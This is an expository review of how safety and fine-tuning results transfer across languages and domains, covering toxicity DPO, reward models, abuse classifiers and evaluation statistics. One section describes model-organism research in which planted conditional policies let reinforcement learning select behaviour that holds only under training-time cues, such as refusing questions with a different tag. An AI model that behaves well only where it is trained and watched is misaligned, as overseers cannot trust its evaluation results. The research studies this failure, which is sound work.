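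## Whether safety training carries over to new languages and new domains

Developers also fine-tune models to avoid toxic text, prefer better answers or flag harmful posts. They often use English examples and a limited range of requests, but people then use the models in other languages and for other purposes. The trained behaviour may also fail to carry over in these cases, because of the language, the domain or both.

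A safety score for one language and one kind of request fills only one cell of a two-by-two comparison of language and domain, so it can't show how much safety drops when either changes. Even scores in two languages can mislead if nobody measured the model before training. For example, English-only training might lower the share of toxic outputs from 60% to 5% in English and from 10% to 5% in Hindi. The final scores are the same, but the training removed eleven-twelfths of the toxic outputs in English and only half in Hindi.

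### English-only training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, measured toxicity in 17 languages before and after training. They trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the models favour the non-toxic one. Each model generated 25 short continuations of every test prompt, and an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated them. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

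| Model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the two smallest models but less than 2% of the weights of the larger ones.

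English training reduced toxicity in many languages, but the study doesn't give a target drop because the researchers didn't train the same models on toxic and non-toxic text in a target language such as Korean. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least pretraining text. The reduction in a language correlated at 0.73 with how well mGPT's hidden states matched sentences in that language to their English translations. This fits the account that transfer depends on shared representations.

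Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside mGPT. Using English data, they found 36 of its 196,608 neurons that contributed to toxic output. Several of these neurons promoted words with similar meanings in many languages. When the researchers turned the 36 neurons down by hand, average toxicity over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO training in English also made these neurons less active in every language, so it had suppressed neurons that the languages shared.

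Part of the reduction in toxicity may come from less fluent writing. All six models wrote less predictable text after training, which usually means less fluent text, and a garbled insult may not register as toxic. Li and colleagues didn't test the models on a new kind of English text. They also didn't measure how far culture-specific toxicity fell, although some of the test prompts were written to provoke it. Those prompts could have shown what happens when the content changes along with the language.

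The result doesn't extend to all safety training. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse harmful instructions carried over poorly to other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of data.

### Reward models in other languages

A reward model scores answers by how good people would find them. Developers use it to train another model or to pick the best of several answers. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve a model that writes in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages and chatbot replies in three.

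Reward models trained in one language generally helped in another. Human judges preferred the improved model's output to the original model's in up to about 70% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. When PaLM-2-L, a large language model, judged the summaries, the win rate for summaries that the reward model picked as the best of several averaged 58.8% over the 30 pairs of different languages. Machine-translating the ratings and training a reward model in the target language gave 57.5%.

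Wu and colleagues also had reward models trained in each target language, so they could measure something close to a target drop. It was sometimes negative, meaning that the foreign reward model produced better output than the local one. They suggest that a reward model learns to favour certain words in its own language, and that a model writing in that language learns to overuse them, while a model writing in another language rarely produces them. The evidence for this is thin, because word counts explained almost as much of the variation in a reward model's scores in other languages (63%) as in its own (65%). If the explanation is right, though, it helps when a bad cue fails to transfer.

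One of their experiments also shows how a domain difference can look like a language problem. Before using a reward model, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. When Wu and colleagues replaced the target-language examples with examples machine-translated from another language, the summaries got much worse. Much of the loss came from a change in domain, because the examples in each language came from different sources, such as news in one and how-to articles in another. Most of the gap closed when the researchers instead back-translated the target language's own examples, which added translation errors but kept the domain. The gap also shrank when they used only how-to articles in every language. They left the question of whether a reward model itself carries over to a new domain for future work.

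*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) varied the kind of request as well as the language. The benchmark has about 2,870 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, machine-translated from English into 23 languages and filtered by people. A reward model is counted as correct when it prefers the better answer. For the ten best models, average accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English for chat and for safety, but only about 2 points lower for reasoning. Individual models differed far more, as the table of drops in percentage points shows. A minus sign means the model did better outside English.

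| Reward model | Chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.6 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Command R+ | 0.8 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 20.4 | 11.5 | −1.0 |

Command R+ lost almost 10 points on safety when the language changed but very little on chat, so testing it only on chat would miss the safety drop. Testing URM Llama 3.1 8B only on safety would miss its much larger drop on chat. The language drop also varied by domain in M-ABSA.

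The benchmark doesn't show how much a change of domain lowers the score, because we would need to know which kinds of request each reward model was trained on, and the ten models had different training data. Gureja and colleagues also found that better translations raised the scores, so part of each language drop comes from the test's translations. Researchers could run a controlled version with existing data by training a reward model on English chat alone and testing it on all of MM-Eval. MM-Eval, one of the benchmarks used in *mR3* (2025) to evaluate newer multilingual reward models, has chat, reasoning and safety questions in 18 languages.

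### Abuse classifiers under both shifts

A dataset with both shifts already exists for classifiers that flag abusive text. *XHATE-999* (Glavaš, Karan and Vulić, 2020) uses 999 English texts from three sources: 600 comments by Wikipedia editors, 300 posts from Twitter and Facebook, and 99 comments on Fox News stories. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the texts into German, Croatian, Russian, Albanian and Turkish, with instructions to keep each text as abusive as the original. The test content is therefore almost the same in every language, whereas Bokaei and colleagues used a different dataset for each language.

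Glavaš and colleagues measured domain shift by fine-tuning the English model RoBERTa on each of the three sources and testing it on all three. The table shows F1 scores.

| Fine-tuned on | Wikipedia | Social media | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (71,754 examples) | 87.8 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Social media (10,341) | 82.6 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| Fox News (919) | 54.8 | 57.1 | 70.3 |

The target drop is 26.8 points from Wikipedia to social media, but 5.2 points in the other direction. The model trained on social media scored higher on Wikipedia than on social media, so its source drop is negative. Some of the loss probably comes from differing definitions, as with the hate-speech datasets. Annotators marked personal attacks in the Wikipedia data, aggression in the social media data and hatefulness in the Fox News data.

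For language shift, the researchers fine-tuned XLM-R in English and tested it on the translations. The next table gives its average F1 over the five other languages and, for English, its best score with either kind of training data.

| Test source | English, best score | Other languages, trained on the same source | Other languages, trained on all three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 89.2 | 63.6 | 75.6 |
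| Social media | 76.0 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| Fox News | 59.3 | 58.6 | 42.2 |

When the classifier was trained and tested on the same source, switching languages lowered F1 by about 26 points for Wikipedia comments and by no more than 2 for the other two sources. Glavaš and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to English expressions in the large Wikipedia training set, whose texts are also longer. But the classifiers for the other two sources also had less skill to lose. According to the translators' instructions, about half of the texts are abusive. If that holds for each source and F1 refers to the abusive class, flagging every text would score about 67, so classifiers that scored 59 and 76 in English would have had little skill to begin with.

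The Wikipedia row offers evidence on a question from the previous section, whether cues learned in fine-tuning also contribute to language drops. Adding English social media posts and Fox News comments increased the training data by only 16% and included no text in the test languages, but it raised the average score in those languages by 12 points. In English, the same addition raised RoBERTa's score by only 2.9 points. The wider range of English text may have kept the classifier from relying on expressions that work only in English Wikipedia comments. If so, faulty cues contribute to the language drop, and training on more varied domains can reduce it.

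The added data may instead have made the classifier more likely to flag any text. When XLM-R classified an English text correctly but its translation incorrectly, the error was missed abuse in 90% of cases, so a lower threshold for flagging would have corrected many of these errors. The missed texts included idioms ("bird brain"), deliberate misspellings and words whose usual meaning is harmless. Glavaš and colleagues don't report a similar breakdown for errors across domains, so the two kinds of error can't be compared.

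To improve transfer, they also further pretrained XLM-R on up to 200,000 web sentences in the test language. Random sentences raised the average score on the Wikipedia comments from 63.6 to 72.2, and sentences containing abusive words raised it to 73.9. Turkish gained most, going from 48.8 to 65.3. They did the same with RoBERTa in English, which allows a comparison with domain shift. Random sentences raised its average score over the six pairs of different sources from 58.6 to 62.6, but abusive sentences lowered it to 54.3, so the abusive text that helped in a new language harmed transfer to a new domain.

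The extra text had less chance of helping under domain shift, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the criterion of different remedies than it looks. RoBERTa had already seen a lot of English, whereas XLM-R had seen much less Turkish or Albanian. The extra English sentences also came from general web pages rather than the source used for testing. Lai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using unlabelled text from the target under both shifts, and this text reduced errors in both cases.

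Glavaš and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on one source and tested on a different source in another language, such as one trained only on English Wikipedia comments and tested on German social media posts. Whenever they changed the language, they trained on the source they tested on or on all three sources together, so how the two shifts interact remains unknown. The Fox News scores fell in most languages when they added other sources to the training data, and they infer from this that the model can't handle both shifts at once. But the training data still included Fox News comments, and with only 99 test items the scores are unreliable. Anyone with the dataset could test the missing combinations by running the existing classifiers on the rest of the test texts.

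### Training that selects a behaviour

A model can also fail after a shift even when it is capable of giving the right answer. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes how this could happen if a model learns cues that distinguish training from deployment and changes its behaviour accordingly. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models with this fault. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the animals biologists breed to study disease.

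A conditional policy is a rule that ties behaviour to a feature of the prompt, such as "answer questions with tag A and refuse questions with tag B". Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of several policies and follows policy i with probability wᵢ:

- P(output | prompt) = Σ wᵢ × πᵢ(output | prompt)

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training prompts, and R = Σ wᵢrᵢ the average reward of the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues write each wᵢ as exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ), keep the policies themselves fixed, and show that training changes η at this rate:

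- dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

A policy that earns above-average reward on the training prompts gains weight, and eventually only the policies with the highest reward on those prompts remain. The formula doesn't include how a policy behaves on any other prompt.

If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead during training. When safety training uses only English prompts, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" earn the same reward. If both policies exist in the model, the reward can't favour the first over the second, so the outcome depends on which was more likely at the start.

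In the main experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice science questions with tag A and refused those with tag B, while Bob did the reverse. The model learned to play each about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with tag A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with tag A and fell from 40% to zero with tag B, although the questions were identical, because the model now always answered as Alice. Training on tag B had the opposite effect. Three other models behaved in the same way, including Gemma 3 27B, whose accuracy rose from 46% to 92% with one tag and fell from 44% to zero with the other.

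The model didn't need an artificial tag. In another experiment, one character answered science questions (ARC-Easy) and refused reading-comprehension questions (RACE-Middle), and the other did the reverse. Only content and format distinguished the two sets of questions. After reinforcement learning on reading comprehension, accuracy on those questions rose from 17% to 34%, and accuracy on the science questions fell from 37% to zero. This is close to a domain shift, since both sets contain English multiple-choice questions but test different skills.

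Barzdukas and colleagues did not test whether the language of a prompt can act as such a cue. One of their experiments involved language, but only in the model's reasoning. One policy reasoned in English and answered questions with tag A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered questions with tag B. After training on tag B, the model reasoned in Chinese for 95% of the questions with tag A and answered only 11% of them correctly, down from 55%. The tag still determined which questions each policy would answer.

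The mechanism does not rule out language as a cue, and a model can detect the language of a prompt at least as easily as the difference between two sets of exam questions. If language did act as a cue, a language drop and a domain drop could come from the same process and differ only in the cue. In that process, training selects a policy that behaves well only under the conditions where it earned its reward.

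The experiments show that this failure is possible, but not that ordinary safety training produces it. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the policies themselves and say that their models may not resemble natural failures. In mGPT, however, English training to reduce toxicity made the same neurons less active in all 17 languages, which would be unexpected if the model had learned to be polite only in English. None of the studies described here made the same check for the refusal of harmful requests, which earlier work found to transfer poorly between languages.

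## A test procedure and what a robustness claim can rest on

Developers often test a fine-tuned model on one new dataset and use the score to predict how it will do on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) checked whether this works for textual entailment. They fine-tuned eight models from three families (OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM) on up to 128 English examples from either SNLI or MNLI. They then evaluated each model on the other dataset and six further entailment tests. They removed the neutral items, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

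No model did well on every dataset. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a test built by scrambling the words of sentences.

A single table of scores can't show whether success on one test predicts success on another, because a better model tends to do better on all of them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this for image classifiers, whose scores on shifted data closely followed their scores on ordinary data. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the effect of the in-domain score:

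1. They saved each model at many points during fine-tuning and measured its accuracy on all eight tests each time.
2. For each out-of-distribution test d, they fitted a curve f that predicts accuracy on d from in-domain accuracy. The residual, e = accuracy on d − f(in-domain accuracy), is positive when the model does better on d than its in-domain score would suggest.
3. They correlated the residuals of each pair of tests.

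The table shows the correlation between SciTail, which comes from science exams, and RTE, a general entailment test, for five of the models. A high positive correlation means that when a model does unexpectedly well on one test, it tends to do so on the other.

| Model | Fine-tuned on MNLI | Fine-tuned on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.93 | 0.53 |
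| OLMo2 13B | −0.74 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.61 | 0.31 |

For OLMo2 7B, the sign of the correlation between tests depends on the training data. SmolLM's correlations were positive for all 21 pairs of tests after training on MNLI, but negative for 9 of the 21 after training on SNLI. Boglioni and colleagues found no clear trend by model family, model size or training data.

The individual correlations are less reliable than their size suggests. When the researchers fitted a straight line instead of a curve, the correlation for OLMo2 7B after MNLI training went from −0.93 to 0.90. They prefer the curves, which fit better, but a correlation that changes sign with the choice of regression is weak evidence of how that pair of tests is related. OLMo2 7B also scored only 55% on SciTail, close to guessing. Models saved at neighbouring points in one training run resemble each other, so there are fewer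 independent observations than saved models. The study gives good reason not to rely on one out-of-distribution test, but weak evidence about which tests have correlated results.

### A multilingual version

This study uses only English data, so it applies to language shift only by analogy. Results in one language might predict results in another much better than results on one English dataset predict results on another, especially if the test items in the two languages are translations of each other.

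XNLI can be used to test language shift and domain shift separately and together. Its test set (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, *XNLI*, 2018) has 250 sentences from each of ten text sources, including government documents, telephone calls and fiction. Annotators wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, which gave 750 items per source in every language. The English training data cover only five of the ten sources, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017). The English items from the other five sources provide domain shift. Translated items provide language shift if their source is in the training data, and joint shift if it is not.

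Researchers could fine-tune many models on the English training data, calculate residuals in the same way, and compare the residuals' average correlation for three kinds of pairs: two new languages, two new sources, and a new language with a new source. If the two shifts are one failure, the third correlation should be about as high as the others. If the first two are high and the third is near zero, how well a model holds up in new languages does not predict how well it holds up in new domains, which is the fifth criterion of distinctness. If all three are low, neither "robust to new languages" nor "robust to new domains" would describe a general property of a model.

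Each language needs different test items, because the German and French versions of the same item share its peculiarities, which would raise the correlation between languages. The in-domain score also needs its own items. Since the criterion is about models, the comparison should include several pretrained models, not only successive versions of one.

Besides having translation errors, XNLI is weak for this purpose because its fiction genre represents only one author's style. All of its fiction comes from one novel, *Captain Blood*.

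### The procedure

A developer who wants to know how one model copes with both shifts can use a smaller test, in this order:

1. Choose at least two languages and two domains in addition to those of the fine-tuning data. This gives nine cells. One new language should be close to the source and common in pretraining, and the other should be neither.
2. Fill every cell with labelled test items. If some are translations, run the four-way translation control.
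3. Use the same task, label definitions, label frequencies and training size throughout. Ask the same annotators, where possible, to relabel a sample from several cells, because guidelines alone don't guarantee that people apply them alike.
4. Fine-tune a model in each cell, so that target drops are available as well as source drops.
5. Repeat every fine-tuning run with several random seeds, and decide beforehand which saved version of the model to test.
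6. Check the metric and the tokenisation in each language before looking at the results. Missing spaces in Chinese produced a false failure in M2QA. Feeding the scoring program correct answers, some in slightly different formats, would reveal many such faults. A program that always gives the same answer provides a useful minimum score.
7. Report every drop, every interaction and their 95% intervals, in percentage points and in log-odds.

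With five seeds, the nine cells require 45 fine-tuning runs. Developers without training data in the new cells can skip the fourth step, but then they can't tell whether a low score comes from a hard test or from failed transfer.

Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the training examples, matters more here than in ordinary tests. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization* (2022) notes that scores vary little between runs in the fine-tuning language but much more in other languages. Its explanation is that fine-tuning in one language leaves many solutions that work equally well in that language but unequally well in others, and the training data don't favor any one of them. A developer who looks only at the stable English score would underestimate how much the language drop varies between runs.

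Choosing which saved version of a model to evaluate raises the same difficulty. *Don't Use English Dev* (2020) finds that, for other languages, picking the version that scores best on English development data is close to picking at random. It recommends also reporting the score of the version that does best on development data in the target language. That score is the highest that fine-tuning in English achieved, while the usual one is what a developer without labelled data in the target language would get.

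Reporting the interaction on two scales guards against a conclusion that holds on only one of them. In the earlier invented example of English and German reviews and news, with 500 independent items per cell, the interaction of 8 points would have an interval from about 1.6 to 14.4, which excludes zero. In log-odds, the interaction of 0.18 would have an interval from about −0.33 to 0.70, which includes zero. The researcher could then report that German news loses more points than the separate drops predict, but not that the two shifts make each other worse on every reasonable scale.

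Nine cells also allow eight comparisons, which are two language drops, two domain drops and four interactions. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all the comparisons made, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

### How many items each cell needs

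For accuracy p on n independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error:

- standard error of one cell = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interaction combines four cells, so their squared standard errors add up:

- standard error of the interaction = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃² + SE₄²)

With accuracy near 85% and 500 items per cell, the standard error is 1.6 points for one cell and 3.2 for the interaction. Multiplying the latter by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points for the interaction. The table repeats the calculation for larger tests. Its last column gives the true interaction that a study would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

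| Items per cell | Interval on one drop | Interval on the interaction | Interaction detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±6.3 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±3.1 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.0 | 2.8 |

Many of the drops in earlier sections were smaller than 5 points, so 500 items would often be too few even to establish a drop. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that experiments in natural language processing are often too small to detect the effects being studied.

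Interactions are also likely to be smaller than the drops themselves. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect, where the main effect is the average over both halves of the design. The interaction estimate has twice the standard error of the main effect, so it needs 4² = 16 times the data. A drop measured from a single source cell is noisier than that average, so the factor is 8 if the interaction is half the size of the drop and 2 if they are the same size.

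Collecting too little data can hide an interaction or exaggerate its size. In Gelman's example, a study has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and statistically significant estimates are on average more than three times the true value. A striking interaction found in a small grid is therefore probably exaggerated.

These figures assume independent items, which many datasets lack. XNLI has 5,010 test items per language, according to *Nearest Neighbour Few-Shot Learning for Cross-lingual Classification* (2021), or about 500 per source. But three hypotheses share each premise, so misreading one premise can produce three errors. Pooling the five sources with training data into one group and the five without into another would give about 2,500 items per cell and an interval of ±2.8 points, or somewhat wider after allowing for shared premises.

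Translations of one question are not independent either. MGSM's 2,500 items are 250 maths problems in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this dependence, the standard error of the average score was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

The same similarity is an advantage when the aim is to compare languages. If English and German versions of an item tend to be right or wrong together, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation in difficulty. Miller gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it also works for one model that answers two versions of them:

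- standard error of a paired difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The interaction is the language drop in news minus the language drop in reviews, and parallel items allow pairing in both domains. With r = 0.5, the interval for 500 items per cell shrinks from ±6.3 to ±4.4 points, the same width as with 1,000 independent items per cell. With r = 0.7, it shrinks to ±3.4.

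Pairing helps with target drops under either shift, since these always compare two models on the same items. A source drop between domains can't be paired, because a product review has no counterpart in the news.

Adding test items does not remove the variation between training runs. If the interaction varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs give an interval of about ±3.7 points even with unlimited test data, and 20 runs give ±1.4. Variation of this size is plausible. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 over five seeds on its least stable task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed produced roughly twice as much variation as the error bars researchers usually quote. The simplest way to account for seed variation is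 to calculate the interaction separately for each seed and look at the spread.

### From a result to a claim

The table assumes that the developer has chosen a margin in advance, which is the largest drop that would not matter in practice.

| Result | Likely reading | Next check | Claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language drop only | The fine-tuned behaviour carries over to the new domains but not fully to the new languages | Run the translation control and compare source and target drops | The model loses this much in these languages, and any loss in these domains is below the margin |
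| Domain drop only | The behaviour carries over to the new languages, but some cues or label rules don't fit the new domains | Relabel a sample from each domain under the source guidelines | The model loses this much in these domains, and any loss in these languages is below the margin |
| Both drops, and they add up | The shifts combine simply on this scale, whether they have one cause or two | Look for a change to the model that alters only one drop | Each shift lowers the score, and the sum predicts the joint score in these cells |
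| Both drops, with an interaction | The separate drops don't predict the joint score | Check target drops, the other scale, and the joint cell for faults in text or scoring | The joint drop differs from the sum by this much in these cells |
| Neither drop | Transfer works here, or the test is too easy | Try a more distant language and domain, and look for test items in the pretraining data | Any loss under the tested shifts is below the margin |

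The margin matters because a drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. With 500 items per cell, a test would miss a true domain drop of 4 points more than half the time, and the result would look like "language drop only". A claim of no important drop requires the whole interval to lie below the margin. If the margin is 3 points, a measured drop of 1 point with an interval from −3.4 to 5.4 shows neither that there is a drop nor that any drop is smaller than the margin. Likewise, a claim that two drops add up requires both ends of the interval for the interaction to be close to zero.

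*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such margins before testing whether a model's behaviour has changed. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Developers can add a similar check to a grid by splitting the source test items at random and measuring the "drop" from one half to the other. The interval for this drop should nearly always include zero. If it often doesn't, the intervals are too narrow.

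Each of the five patterns can show at most that the two shifts are distinct failures in the weakest sense, because the grid measures only the size of the drops. To test for selective change, researchers can run the whole grid before and after an intervention, such as randomising the lowest layers or balancing a misleading cue in the training data. Because the test items are the same both times, researchers can pair the results by item, which makes the comparison more precise. The result to look for is the double dissociation described in the first section.

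### What untested shifts leave open

Even a well-filled grid leaves out most languages and domains. One way to estimate performance without target labels is to reweight the source examples to resemble unlabelled target text. If the target has more long reviews, long reviews in the source count for more. This works only if the reweighting accounts for every difference that affects the model's errors.

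Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, examine what happens when it doesn't. Some relevant differences are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text, but the model's internal representation loses them. Lin and colleagues add an allowance for both kinds to the usual estimate:

- worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

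Two of these terms, σ and ν, come from the data. σ is large when the observed features predict the model's errors poorly, and ν is large when the source needs heavy reweighting to resemble the target. The other three describe the omitted variables and have to be assumed. C_Y is how much those variables would improve the prediction of the errors, C_D is how much more they would reveal about the difference between source and target, and ρ is how closely these two effects are correlated. If any of the three is zero, the omitted variables cause no bias.

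In an invented example, the adjusted error rate is 10%, σ = 0.3 and ν = 1.2. The worst-case error rate is then 13.6% if the product of the three assumed terms is 0.1, and 28% if it is 0.5. The bound is therefore only as reliable as the value assumed for that product. To choose a plausible value, Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features and measuring how much difference they make, though the unknown variables may be stronger than the known ones.

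The method was tested on GPT-4.1 with a set of school maths problems and two altered versions, one with different surface details, such as the numbers, and one with different logic. The usual adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both, and the omitted variables were much stronger when the logic had changed. An adjustment based on how the text looks would therefore miss more when the logic changes than when only surface details do.

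In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained simple hate-speech classifiers on comments from Reddit and tested them on posts from another platform, Gab. Allowing for omitted variables helped most when the product of the three terms was about 0.06. The best value was about 0.8 in a test of emotional tone, where the source and target writers had different intentions. Omitted variables may therefore matter little when the platform changes but the language is still English, though Lin and colleagues point out that the Reddit comments came from communities whose users probably resemble Gab's. In both experiments, larger allowances eventually made the models worse.

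The bound suits domain shift better than language shift. It assumes that any text that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, which is reasonable for two kinds of English comments. But English data contains almost no German sentences to reweight. A multilingual model may represent a German sentence much like its English translation, but treating the two as the same assumes that changing the language doesn't affect the errors, which is what the test is meant to find out. Developers can therefore report a worst case for a new English domain, along with the assumption behind it, but they need labelled test items in any new language.
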